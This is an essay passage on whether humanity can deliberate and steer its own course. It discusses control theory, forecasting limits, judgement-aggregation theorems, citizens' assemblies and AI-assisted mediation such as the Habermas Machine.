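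His remedy is to give people more opportunity and money to leave jobs, products and situations that make them unhappy, because it is easier for people to tell what makes them unhappy than to design something that suits everyone. This may be good advice within a country, but it does little for humanity's course as a whole, because people can't escape global warming by leaving the planet.

### A mathematical limit on control

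The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In 1956 he stated a limit that applies to any controller, which he called the law of requisite variety:

V_O ≥ V_D − V_R

Variety here means the logarithm of the number of different possibilities. V_D is the variety of the disturbances a controller faces, V_R is the variety of its responses, and V_O is the variety of the outcomes.

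Suppose the wind can push a ship to the right of its course by any whole number of degrees from 1 to 16, and the helmsman can correct to the left by only 1, 5, 9 or 13 degrees. If he always makes the largest correction that doesn't overshoot, the ship ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees to the right. No other set of four corrections could reduce the 16 drifts to fewer than four outcomes. Each correction produces a given outcome, such as 2 degrees to the right, for only one drift, so at most four drifts can lead to the same outcome. In logarithms to base 2, the drifts have a variety of 4 and the corrections a variety of 2, which leaves a variety of at least 2, or four outcomes.

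People will fail to control some disturbances, however clever they are, if the world produces more kinds of disturbance than humanity has responses and no single response deals equally well with two kinds. The second condition often doesn't hold. Health workers eradicated smallpox by repeating one procedure in thousands of very different places. Surroundings can also reduce the variety of disturbances. If a heavier keel reduced the 16 drifts to eight, a helmsman with four well-chosen corrections could reduce the outcomes to two.

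*The Law of Requisite Variety*, an encyclopedia entry on Ashby's principle, describes a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its random movements, yet finds food and avoids poison in a complicated environment. The example shows that a very simple creature can cope by trying one thing after another, as long as it survives its mistakes. This doesn't contradict the mathematics, because choosing between two actions ten times already allows 1,024 different sequences.

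### Hierarchies and networks

The complexity scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam applies a similar argument to human organisations in *Complexity Rising*. In a pure hierarchy, two workers can coordinate only through a boss they share, so requests between departments have to go through someone above both. The organisation's coordinated behaviour therefore cannot be more complex than the person at the top can handle. An ancient army could be enormous because its soldiers did simple things together. Feeding a modern city is more complex because thousands of shops and restaurants have different needs that change every day. A central planner could manage it only by limiting supply to a few products in a few shops.

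Networks, in which people deal with one another directly, do not have this limit. Bar-Yam compares them to a brain, which can do far more complicated things than any of its neurons. Real organisations mix hierarchies and networks, since employees talk across departments even in strict hierarchies.

Siegenfeld and Bar-Yam (2022), in *A Formal Definition of Scale-dependent Complexity*, extend Ashby's law to multiple scales, so that a system must be at least as complex as its surroundings at each scale, from small local events to very large ones. They describe this condition as necessary but not sufficient, so a system can meet it and still fail. *An Introduction to Complex Systems Science and its Applications* (2019) gives the eurozone as a possible example of a mismatch in complexity. Its monetary policy cannot vary between member countries, while taxes and spending vary by country but hardly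 respond to the needs of the eurozone as a whole.

Humanity seems to have the same problem on a larger scale. Nearly 200 states can each respond to local troubles in their own way, but humanity as a whole can respond in very few ways. A world government with one office at the top would not solve this, which supports Sandberg's view that autonomy doesn't need a single ruler.

However, networks have the drawback that they can adapt well without any collective reflection. The network that feeds a city, for example, works well without anyone examining its aims. Bar-Yam also thinks individuals cannot fully understand the collective behaviour of a civilisation as complex as ours.

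### Can a society guide itself?

Modern societies try to guide themselves. *Transforming the Active Orientation* lists what Americans hope to achieve, including faster growth, less inequality, a healthier environment and an end to war, and describes this as re-engineering much of the physical and social world. Sociologists have disagreed for decades about whether any society can do this.

Amitai Etzioni argued in *The Active Society* (1968) that a society can steer itself if it has the right institutions. It needs knowledge, commitment to its aims and the power to pursue them, and its members need a real part in forming a consensus. Etzioni thought totalitarian states exercised plenty of control without enough consensus. Western democracies had more consensus but too little control, so they drifted and acted mainly in crises. He thought no society yet fully met all these conditions.

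Etzioni also proposed handling complexity through what he called mixed scanning. He imagined watching the weather with two cameras, one covering the whole sky in little detail and the other zooming in on whatever looked suspicious in the first camera's images. Decision-makers could likewise review everything roughly and study only a few things closely. They would miss some dangers, but they wouldn't have to understand the whole world before acting.

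The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann thought no one could steer modern society because it has no top or centre from which anyone could represent the whole. In his theory, society consists of separate systems such as law, the economy, science and politics, each with its own way of sorting the world. Courts deal with whether something is legal, businesses with whether it pays and scientists with whether it is true. Politics is just one of these systems. A government can fine polluters, but a company treats the fine as one cost among others.

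In a 1988 debate with Luhmann, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf objected that Luhmann had left out organisations. A ministry or a trade union employs lawyers, economists and scientists, and can bargain with others across the boundaries that Luhmann described. Scharpf had also compared how four European countries coped with the economic crisis of the 1970s. In 1975, British inflation passed 20 per cent, while Austria kept inflation below 10 per cent and unemployment around 2 per cent. Scharpf traced such differences largely to how unions, central banks and governments worked together. The strong effect of these arrangements would be hard to explain if steering were impossible.

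Scharpf's argument is stronger than Luhmann's when applied to countries. Luhmann may still be closer to the truth about the world as a whole, which has fewer organisations with the authority to enforce a bargain. Scharpf himself found that by the early 1980s international capital markets had sharply narrowed what national governments could do.

### How far ahead can people see?

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about two decades collecting forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics. On average, their forecasts were little more accurate than giving every outcome the same probability, and less accurate than simple statistical rules. Tetlock later wrote that their accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts about five years ahead. Other forecasts have done much better.

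| What people forecast | How far ahead | How well they did |
|---|---|---|
| World events, in an American forecasting tournament of 2011–2015 | Mostly under a year | The best forecasters did better 300 days ahead than ordinary ones did 100 days ahead |
| The spread of nuclear weapons, and changes in borders | 5 to 25 years | Specialists beat generalists on weapons but not on borders |
| World population in 2000, by the United Nations in 1958 | 42 years | Forecast about 6.3 billion, actual figure about 6.1 billion |
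| Global temperature, in 17 projections published from 1970 to 2007 | 10 to 47 years | 10 matched what happened, and 14 did after correction for actual emissions and other influences on the climate |

People can see decades ahead where change is slow or follows known physics. Several of the temperature projections that Zeke Hausfather and colleagues evaluated in 2020 went wrong mainly because modellers misjudged how much people would emit, not how the atmosphere would respond. That fits Friedman's point that human behaviour is the hard part to predict.

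The evidence is limited. When the researcher Luke Muehlhauser looked for long-range forecasts in 2019, he found few that were precise enough to check and came with stated probabilities. Population may also be unusually easy to forecast, since most people who will be alive in twenty years have already been born. Nobody has shown that people can predict politics or new technology a generation ahead, and a plan for humanity's whole course would require predicting both.

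### Minds suited to small groups

Foresight helps little if people don't care about what they foresee. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that human morality evolved for life in small groups with simple tools. In their account, people care most about those close to them and about the near future. People also feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent, and they hardly feel responsible for harm they cause together with millions of others. Climate change is a harm of this last kind, and much of it will fall on distant people and future generations.

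Concern also doesn't grow much with the number of victims. In an American survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to save birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was about $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

Persson and Savulescu doubt that voters with this psychology will accept the sacrifices needed to address distant dangers. In addition to ordinary moral education, they recommend research into moral enhancement, meaning drugs or genetic changes that would make people more altruistic and just.

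Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell reply in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that human moral psychology is much more flexible than this. People with the same evolved minds abolished slavery and came to care about strangers and animals. Buchanan and Powell think that concern widens when people feel secure and narrows when they feel threatened, so better institutions can widen it considerably without any change in biology. The philosopher John Harris also prefers education and reasoning, and objects that making people unable to choose badly would take away a freedom worth having.

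The critics are right that moral psychology is not a fixed barrier, but their examples are easier cases than future generations. Olaudah Equiano could publish his life story, while people who will live in 2300 cannot tell anyone today what they want. Institutions can partly make up for this because they don't depend on constant sympathy. Taxpayers fund hospitals for strangers whether or not they feel anything for them.

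### Steering by correcting mistakes

People may be able to steer the world without predicting all of it if they can notice and correct their mistakes. A helmsman watches the compass and turns the wheel when the ship drifts, without forecasting every gust. Karl Popper, who denied that anyone could predict the course of history, recommended the same approach to politics in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). In what he called piecemeal social engineering, reformers change one institution at a time, compare the result with what they expected, and adjust. If they rebuild a whole society at once, he argued, they can't tell which change caused which result, so they can't learn from their mistakes.

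The mathematician John von Neumann took a similar view of technology in a 1955 essay, which the physicist Michael Nielsen quotes in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). Von Neumann expected no general cure for technology's dangers and put his hope in "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

To run her own life, an ordinary adult mostly needs to be able to correct her mistakes, and humanity sometimes manages to correct its own, as it did with HFCs. This answers most of the objection from Hayek, Friedman and the forecasting record, because all of that evidence is about how badly people predict, and correcting mistakes requires much less prediction.

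To correct a mistake, people still need to know enough to recognise it, which means distinguishing the effects of a policy from those of everything else that happened at the same time. This is easier when different places try different policies than when the whole world adopts the same one at once.

People also have to act before a mistake becomes entrenched. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A new technology is easy to change while nobody knows what harm it will do, but by the time the harm is clear, too much depends on the technology to change it easily. Leaded petrol is a bad case of this. Doctors warned of lead poisoning when it went on sale in the United States in 1923, but the last country to stop selling it for cars, Algeria, did so in 2021.

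People can't correct a mistake if the first one is final. Nielsen worries about "recipes for ruin", simple, cheap instructions that would let an ordinary person or small group do catastrophic damage to humanity. Nobody knows of one today, but he thinks people will probably find some if science continues under existing institutions. Whether a discovery is ruinous may depend on what came before it. For example, a disease that would devastate one population does nothing to another that is already immune. So the order in which people develop technologies can matter a great deal, and they have to get it right in advance.

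People need foresight only about irreversible steps, and they have sometimes had it. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists calculated whether the explosion could set off a runaway reaction in the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it couldn't. But in 1954, American weapon designers overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The bomb they tested at Bikini Atoll exploded with about 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, and its fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. An error like that in the 1945 calculation could have ended human history. A safer rule is to put off a step that might be irreversible until the evidence is very good, as the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria proposed, and following it takes patience and agreement more than intelligence.

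### Would AI make the world easier to steer?

Most of these obstacles fail the first half of the two-part test. People can use networks, local trials and gradual reform without AI, and these methods reduce the need for any one person to understand everything. Persson and Savulescu's argument is not a case for AI either, since they propose a biomedical remedy. An AI adviser could explain how a policy would affect people in 2300, but that would not by itself make voters care about them.

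AI could still add understanding. A language model can read millions of letters and reports that statistics would reduce to a few numbers, which weakens Hayek's argument somewhat, though it has no access to what a shipper or a machinist has never written down. AI might also forecast further ahead than people do, or find patterns that let one response deal with many disturbances. Bar-Yam doubted that a computer could allocate a country's oil, partly because getting all the data in and out would be difficult, but he wrote this before language models existed. A machine that could do it would let a hierarchy handle more complexity, but the people below the machine would have trouble checking its decisions.

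AI would also make the world harder to understand. Bar-Yam points out that organisations are part of one another's surroundings, so when one becomes more complex, the others face a harder task. If every ministry and company used AI, each might understand more while the world became less predictable.

Speed is probably the greater problem, because people can correct mistakes only if they have time to react. On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes, partly because automated trading programs, far simpler than today's AI, responded to one another. Prices recovered most of the loss before most investors knew what had happened. Regulators later slowed trading by introducing automatic pauses for shares whose prices move too far too quickly.

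Nielsen writes that people have dealt surprisingly well with the problems that science creates. He is worried because he expects superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, to bring dangerous discoveries much sooner. Without that prospect, he says he would probably leave the remaining problems to later generations.

To show that humanity can't choose its course without AI, someone would have to identify a danger that arrives too fast for people to correct, that they could neither foresee nor delay, and that AI could handle. Such dangers may exist, and biology could produce one without any help from AI. But if AI is what makes the danger so fast, it would be solving a problem that humanity would not have had without it, or would have had much later. Even so, a government whose rivals already use AI may need it to keep up, because officials can't wait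 for a committee to meet if attacks on the power grid unfold in minutes.

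## Can eight billion people deliberate and reach a judgement?

Shared reflection is slow even when nothing is urgent. If each of the 8.2 billion people alive spoke for one minute, one after another, day and night, the meeting would last about 15,600 years. Someone who listened from birth to age 80 would hear about 0.5 per cent of it.

In *On Democracy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1998) used sums like this to show how size changes democracy. Giving 10,000 citizens ten minutes each would take more than 200 eight-hour days. Elected representatives can't hear from everyone either. The average member of the US House of Representatives then represented more than 400,000 adults, and giving each of them ten minutes would have taken over twenty years at eight hours a day. Dahl concluded that the more citizens a democracy has, the less they can take part directly and the more they must delegate,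 which he called the law of time and numbers.

Most people don't want to speak at every meeting. In a study of Vermont town meetings that Dahl quotes, an average of 139 people attended and 45 spoke. *Participation by Meeting Size*, which covers 1,433 such meetings between 1970 and 1998, shows that somewhat more people spoke at larger meetings, but they were a smaller share of those present. People can talk across any distance on the internet, but they still have only so many hours to listen. In *Polyarchy, Pluralism, and Scale*, Dahl (1984) had already made this point about electronic communication.

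Deliberative Democracy Digest's *Why Millions Can Deliberate* puts more of the blame on how time is organised in modern societies, which treat democracy as something for after work. Shorter working hours would let more people take part. They could also talk in millions of small groups at once, which would give everyone a chance to speak. But what one group learned would still have to reach all the others.

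### Delegates or a random sample

Suppose everyone joined a group of ten, and each group sent one delegate to a new group of ten. After nine such rounds, about eight people would be left to meet in a tenth. At one round a day, the whole process could finish in ten days.

The delegates would have to summarise what their groups had said. If each summary kept 90 per cent of what mattered, about 39 per cent would remain after all nine steps. If each kept 80 per cent, about 13 per cent would remain.

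Minority views could fare much worse. Suppose that 40 per cent of people hold some view, that groups form at random, and that each group sends someone who shares its majority's opinion, tossing a coin if it is evenly split. About 27 per cent of delegates would hold the view after the first round, 6 per cent after the second, and one in 10,000 after the third. The view would almost vanish without anyone having refuted it. Delegates could report their group's minority views, but they would have to do so in every round.

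Groups could avoid this by choosing their delegates by lot, because the view would keep a share of about 40 per cent until few people were left. But if chance picks the delegates, there is little need for ten rounds, since organisers could draw 1,000 people from the whole world at the start.

For a view that half the world holds, the margin of error in a random sample of 1,000 is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031

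In 95 out of 100 random samples of 1,000 people, the share who hold a view will be within about 3 percentage points of the true share. The size of the population hardly matters, so 1,000 people can represent the world about as accurately as they could represent France. All 1,000 could speak for a minute each in less than 17 hours. Robert Dahl proposed bodies of about a thousand randomly chosen citizens, with each body studying a single issue.

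The formula assumes that everyone drawn agrees to take part. In practice many people decline, and those who accept tend to be more interested in politics. Organisers can balance a sample by age or education, but not by every trait that might affect people's opinions. A sample of 1,000 would also have one member for every 8.2 million people, so Switzerland could expect one member and Iceland would usually have none.

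A random sample also leaves nearly everyone out of the discussion. It can show what people might conclude if they all deliberated, but the rest of humanity would still not have deliberated.

### Three voters and a contradiction

A thousand people still have to combine their judgements into one. This can go wrong even with three people who each reason well. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are deciding whether to ban a new technology. They agree that a ban is right if the technology is dangerous and the ban can be enforced, and wrong otherwise.

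| | The technology is dangerous | A ban is enforceable | Ban it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Chloe | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Majorities think that the technology is dangerous and that a ban is enforceable, but a majority rejects the ban. This contradicts the principle that all three accept. List and Pettit (2002) call this the discursive dilemma in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges. With more premises, the result can be even stranger. In one of List and Pettit's examples, employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy safety equipment. A majority accepts each of the three reasons for doing so, but no employee supports giving up the rise.

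The same thing can happen over time. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and the majority may well refuse. Humanity would face this problem if one assembly chose its food policy, another its energy policy and a third its climate targets.

A better voting rule might seem to be the answer, but List and Pettit proved that no rule can always produce a complete and consistent set of judgements if it meets three conditions:

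- It works for every combination of judgements that the members might hold, provided each member's own judgements are complete and consistent.
- It treats all members alike, so only the number of people who accept a statement matters, not who they are.
- It treats all statements alike, so the group's verdict on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

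The collective judgements must also include whatever follows logically from them. The theorem holds for any group of two or more people who judge at least two independent statements, along with the claim that both are true and the denial of that claim.

The table shows why this is so for three people. Exactly two of them accept "the technology is dangerous", two accept "a ban is enforceable" and two accept "don't ban it". A rule that treats members alike and statements alike must therefore accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, the group contradicts its own principle. If it rejects them, the group has to accept "ban it", because a complete set of judgements contains one answer or the other. But the group has also denied that the technology is dangerous and that a ban is enforceable, so it contradicts its principle again. Requiring a two-thirds majority, or any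 other number of votes, would not help.

The economist Kenneth Arrow had proved a similar theorem about rankings in 1951. Suppose the three now rank three policies: a ban, a licence, and no rules. Ana prefers them in that order. Ben puts the licence first, then no rules, then the ban. Chloe puts no rules first, then the ban, then the licence. Two of the three prefer the ban to the licence, two prefer the licence to no rules, and two prefer no rules to the ban. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so whichever policy the group chooses, most of its members would prefer another.

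Arrow's theorem concerns any method that turns people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking without circles. No such method can meet all of these conditions:

- It works for every combination of individual rankings.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on what they think of a third.
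- No single person's preferences always decide the result, whatever everyone else wants.

In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments: Two Impossibility Results Compared*, List and Pettit concluded that the two theorems are related but that neither is a trivial consequence of the other.

### Ways round the theorems

Each theorem shows that any method meeting its conditions will produce contradictions in some cases, though not necessarily in all. A group can avoid them by giving up one of the conditions.

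One option is to vote on the premises and let the conclusion follow. Ana, Ben and Chloe would then ban the technology, although two of them oppose a ban. They would have a consistent position and could give reasons for it, which matters if shared reflection is the aim. But they would have to agree on which statements count as premises, and List and Pettit think there is no independent way to tell. For example, someone certain a ban would be wrong might start from that and conclude that the danger can't be very great. People would also be tempted to vote dishonestly, since Ben could prevent the ban by pretending to think the technology is safe.

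A group can instead let a person or committee resolve contradictions, as company boards often do, but this treats members unequally. Or it can accept only statements with very wide support. If it considers k statements and accepts only those that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support, at least one member must agree with every accepted statement, so the result can't be contradictory. This requires more than two-thirds support for three statements and more than 95 per cent for twenty. A group that required such majorities often couldn't decide anything.

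Deliberation can also help, even if it doesn't lead to agreement. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, showed that the paradox disappears if a group's members can stand in a single row so that, for each statement, everyone who accepts it is on one side of everyone who rejects it. If the number of members is odd, majority voting then gives the judgements of the person in the middle.

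Suppose Chloe learns during the discussion that smugglers could easily get round a ban. She still thinks the technology is safe, but now agrees with Ben that a ban is unenforceable. The three can then be lined up in the order Ana, Ben, Chloe. The majority now thinks, as Ben does, that the technology is dangerous, that a ban is unenforceable and that a ban is therefore wrong, even though Ana and Chloe disagree on all three questions.

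There is some evidence that real discussions have this effect. List, the political scientist James Fishkin and two colleagues reported in 2013 that after random samples of citizens discussed public issues, their rankings of the options were closer to this kind of order, although they did not generally agree more about which option was best. The effect was stronger on less prominent issues, so it may be weakest on the issues where humanity most needs it.

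Both theorems apply to any procedure that turns separate judgements or rankings into collective ones, whether a clerk or a language model carries it out. Letting a model decide how to resolve contradictions would give it special authority, just as it would a committee. An AI mediator might help people to see an issue in a similar way, but human discussion can do that too. The theorems therefore fail both parts of the test, because people can use all the ways round them without AI, and AI would not remove them.

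### Mini-publics without AI

A mini-public is a small, randomly chosen group of citizens who study an issue, discuss it and report a judgement. In Fishkin's version, the deliberative poll, a random sample answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing papers, talks in small groups with trained moderators and questions experts with opposing views. The participants then answer the same questionnaire again in private. Nobody asks them to reach a consensus. Some of Fishkin's more recent online events use an automated moderator, so the earlier ones, with human moderators, are better evidence of what unaided people can do.

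Citizens' assemblies usually last longer and write recommendations together. The table lists some of the best-known mini-publics of both kinds.

| Mini-public | Members | Judgement | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberative polls for eight Texas electricity companies, 1996–1998 | Random samples of customers | Share willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52 to 84 per cent on average | A 1999 law required more renewable power |
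| South Korean panel on two unfinished nuclear reactors, 2017 | 471 citizens | 59.5 per cent for finishing them | Construction resumed |
| Irish Convention on the Constitution, 2012–2014 | 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair | 79 per cent for same-sex marriage | 62 per cent of voters approved it in 2015 |
| Irish Citizens' Assembly on abortion, 2016–2017 | 99 citizens and a judge as chair | 64 per cent for allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons | 66 per cent of voters lifted the constitutional ban in 2018 |
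| French Citizens' Convention for Climate, 2019–2020 | 150 citizens | 149 proposals | Parliament adopted some, often in weaker form |

The South Korean case is the clearest evidence that a mini-public can change what a government does. President Moon Jae-in had promised to cancel the reactors, but accepted the panel's verdict against cancelling them. The panel also voted to reduce the country's reliance on nuclear power in the long run, so it did not simply side with the industry. It is harder to say how much the polls contributed in Texas, because strong winds and federal tax credits also made wind power attractive.

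Fishkin's 2019 event America in One Room is better evidence about how deliberation changes opinions. It brought 523 American voters to a hotel near Dallas for a long weekend, and the researchers compared them with a control group who stayed at home. Among the Republicans who took part, the share who wanted to make undocumented immigrants leave the country before they could apply to live there legally fell from 79 per cent to 40 per cent. The event had no formal link to any legislature, so it is not evidence that anyone in power will act on such changes in opinion.

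In Ireland the assemblies' proposals went to all voters. Politicians had avoided the abortion question for years, and many observers had expected the citizens to recommend something more cautious. The similar results in the assembly and the referendum suggest that the 99 members' views were still close to the public's. But Irish voters don't simply follow assemblies. In March 2024 they rejected, by large majorities, two amendments on family and care that had grown out of another assembly's recommendations, though the government had changed the wording.

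The French convention grew out of the fuel-tax protests of 2018. President Emmanuel Macron asked its members how to cut emissions by at least 40 per cent by 2030 in a spirit of social justice, and promised to pass on their proposals "without filter". He soon rejected three of them, and the government weakened others. The members wanted to ban domestic flights wherever a train could make the journey in under four hours, but the law set the limit at two and a half hours. When they met again in 2021, the members gave the government's response an average mark of about 3 out of 10.

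A later French convention, on the end of life, had more influence. In 2023 about three-quarters of its 184 members favoured some form of assisted dying, and in May 2025 the National Assembly voted for a bill to allow it. Macron had chosen the question, and a majority of the public already supported reform, so the convention was recommending a change that already had political support.

### The first global assemblies

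In 2021 a group of civil society organisations tried the method worldwide, in the Global Assembly. They picked 100 points on a world map by lottery, giving more weight to places where more people live. Local organisations then looked for volunteers near each point. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), participants were then selected from these volunteers to balance the group by age, gender, education and views on climate change. 98 people took part, for a total of 68 hours online, according to the assembly's process plans. They discussed how humanity should deal with the climate and ecological crisis "in a fair and effective way", and wrote a declaration that they presented at the UN climate conference in Glasgow.

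People did the work that some organisers might now give to AI. Facilitators led groups of four to six members, notetakers recorded what was said, editors combined the groups' results, and translators helped members who didn't speak English.

For *Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (2023), Curato, Chalaye and colleagues interviewed participants and staff, surveyed the members and observed the discussions. They found that members from very different backgrounds could learn about the issue together but deliberated less than the organisers had hoped. Members often treated the facilitators as teachers and one another as classmates. Most expert testimony came as recordings, so members had little chance to question the experts. Hardly anyone challenged economic growth or doubted climate change, although many people outside the assembly do one or the other.

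Some of these problems came from inequality between the members. The quality of translation varied, and internet connections failed. Many sessions took place in the evening, which suited office workers but not people who fish before dawn or live under a curfew. One woman in South America travelled twelve kilometres by motorbike to each meeting and then back to a night shift in a restaurant kitchen. More money and time could solve some of this. Better machine translation might help too, but Curato and colleagues also recommend low-tech solutions, because these often work better for people with slow connections.

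The assembly's influence on the climate conference was modest, as its organisers admitted. The UN Secretary-General had endorsed the assembly, and its representatives spoke at five events inside the conference, but no government had agreed beforehand to consider its recommendations.

A second global assembly met online from January to March 2026 to discuss food and climate change. Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective* describes 14 three-hour sessions in professionally moderated groups. The 105 members came from about 60 countries and agreed on 22 recommendations, each with at least 85 per cent support, co-organiser Rich Wilson writes in Democracy Without Borders' *How 105 citizens helped shape the world’s food and climate agenda* (2026). They wanted at least three-quarters of farm subsidies to reward sustainable practices instead of output. Support for protecting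 forests while phasing down industrial animal farming rose by 29 percentage points during the discussions, and some who changed their minds came from livestock-farming communities.

These majorities are impressive for a group that included both Ugandan smallholders and people from large food-exporting countries. But without a control group, nobody can tell how much of the shift came from the discussion and how much from the choice of experts. Support for the full set of recommendations could also have been lower than the 85 per cent support for each one. Up to 15 members could have opposed each recommendation, so in principle every member could have opposed at least three of the 22. A sample of 105 also has a margin of error of nearly 10 percentage points, even if the selection was random.

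The 2021 assembly is a safer example of unaided deliberation than the 2026 assembly because it took place before language models were in wide use. For the 2026 assembly, Global Citizens' Assembly's *Global assemblies* mentions human facilitators, notetakers and local hosts who helped with translation, but it doesn't say whether any of them used language models.

### Misjudging one another

People who want to act together need to know roughly what others think, and on climate change most people seem to get this wrong. For its World Poll in 2021 and 2022, Gallup asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1 per cent of their household income every month to fight global warming. Worldwide, 69 per cent said yes. Respondents also guessed how many people out of 100 in their own country would say yes. The average guess worldwide was 43, and in every country the average guess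 was too low.

The results, published in 2024, suggest that humanity is closer to a shared judgement than people realise. Some 89 per cent wanted their government to do more. Underestimating others' willingness to contribute may also make people less willing to contribute themselves. For each additional percentage point in someone's guess of how many others would contribute, the chance that they would contribute was 0.46 points higher. This doesn't prove that the guess affects willingness, since generous people may assume that others are generous too.

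Diplomats, like the public, underestimate how willing people are to contribute. Fang, Ettinger and Innocenti (2025), in *United Nations Environment Assembly attendees underestimate public willingness to contribute*, found this among people who attended the UN's main environmental meeting in 2024. A negotiator who makes this mistake may well settle for a weaker treaty than the public would accept.

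More recent research casts some doubt on the 69 per cent figure. The psychologist Kevin Tiede and colleagues asked people in Germany and the United States whether they would donate 1 per cent of their household income to the environmental charity WWF, and then gave them the chance. *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) reports that 37 per cent said they would and 4 per cent did. The participants guessed that 34 per cent would say yes, which was nearly right, and that 23 per cent would donate, which was far too high. They tended to overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones, so part of the worldwide gap may come from a general habit of guessing towards the middle.

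People who expressed support but didn't donate may still have been sincere. Someone may refuse to give money alone but gladly vote for a tax that everyone has to pay, as one would expect if people's willingness depends on what others do. But the gap between their answers and their donations does show that a survey answer given in a few seconds is a poor substitute for a considered judgement.

Telling people the truth about public opinion has disappointing effects. The psychologist Sandra Geiger and colleagues surveyed more than 3,500 people in 11 countries. In every country, people underestimated how many others believed in human-caused climate change, by 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia and 20.8 in Brazil, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Pro-Climate Sentiments Are More Common Than You Think*. Showing them the correct figures did little to make them speak up or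 support climate policies. The University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change does little* reports a similar result from a separate German experiment.

These mistakes are an obstacle to collective reflection, but they are weak evidence that it needs AI. Pollsters discovered them through phone calls, home visits and ordinary statistics, and governments could repeat such surveys every year. Getting people to act on what they learn is harder, and nobody has yet shown that AI would do this better than a neighbour would.

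### Why would anyone obey a mini-public?

Even an excellent mini-public has no obvious right to decide for everyone else. The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that a government that simply adopted its conclusions would be asking the public to defer blindly to a few strangers. The public didn't elect them and can't vote them out. Deliberation may even make them less representative, because they have changed their minds for reasons the rest of the public hasn't heard.

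Lafont's objection is strong against mini-publics that make binding decisions, but much weaker against those that advise. The Irish assemblies put a question before voters, who then had months to argue about it. Since 2010, Oregon has sometimes had small panels of citizens study a proposal before a referendum. Each panel writes a short statement of the main facts and arguments, which the state sends to every voter with the official guide to help them reflect on the proposal themselves.

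Authorities can easily ignore a mini-public's advice, as the French convention found, but they often carry out more of it than that case suggests. In 2020 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development examined 55 mini-publics whose results it had information about. In about three-quarters of them, the authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations. Organisers are more likely to report successes, and many of the cases concerned local matters such as planning, so the true rate for large and divisive questions is probably lower.

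A formal duty to respond can make citizens' advice harder to ignore. The parliament of Belgium's German-speaking community has had a permanent citizens' council since 2019. The council chooses topics for citizens' assemblies, and the parliament must debate their recommendations and give reasons if it rejects them. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, also stresses that policymakers must take up climate assemblies' recommendations, not just receive them.

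No body with comparable duties exists for the whole world, and Dahl doubted that one ever would. Citizens would need to understand international decisions about as well as they understand national ones. They would also need politicians who competed for their support across borders, and probably a common identity, so that the losers would accept a decision. Dahl thought it highly unlikely that the world would meet all these requirements. He expected international decisions to keep coming mainly from bargaining between political and bureaucratic elites, and he thought it misleading to call such decisions democratic.

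Dahl asked for popular control roughly as strong as in existing democracies, but humanity could be autonomous to some degree with less. If elites had to answer a global assembly's arguments in public and could reopen a decision later, they would still be bargaining, but shared reflection would have some influence on the result. Dahl's point about losers is harder to answer. A treaty binds the states that sign it, and their citizens mostly accept this because they accept their own governments. It is not clear why a farmer who loses a subsidy should accept the verdict of 105 strangers, most of them from other continents.

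As a small first test, governments could agree to answer each recommendation of a global assembly in writing before the next climate conference. This would cost almost nothing, bind nobody to a policy and require no AI. A coalition that includes Brazil, which held the presidency of the 2025 climate conference, backs the 2026 assembly, but it is much easier for a government to endorse an assembly than to promise to answer its recommendations.

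## What does AI add to collective reflection?

Governments could answer a global assembly's recommendations without AI, but AI might still help people find common ground, foresee the consequences of a choice, and make agreements that last. In experiments, it already does parts of this work at least as well as people, and usually faster and more cheaply. Nearly all of these experiments measured results within minutes or months, and none tested whether a large group changed course and kept to the new one.

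### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known experiment on common ground used a mediator built from language models. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would come to agree. About five people consider a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, without speaking to one another:

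1. Each person spends five minutes writing down an opinion in private, usually with reasons.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements, which combine the opinions in different ways.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, based on what that person wrote.
4. The program runs a simulated election with the predicted rankings and shows the group the most successful drafts.
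5. The members rank these drafts themselves, and each writes a critique of the winner.
6. The program drafts revised statements in light of the critiques, selects the best in the same way, and the members rank those too.
7. The members choose between the first winner and the revised one.

One question takes about 15 minutes. A later paper, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), gives 32 as an example of the number of drafts. It reports that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements people endorsed.

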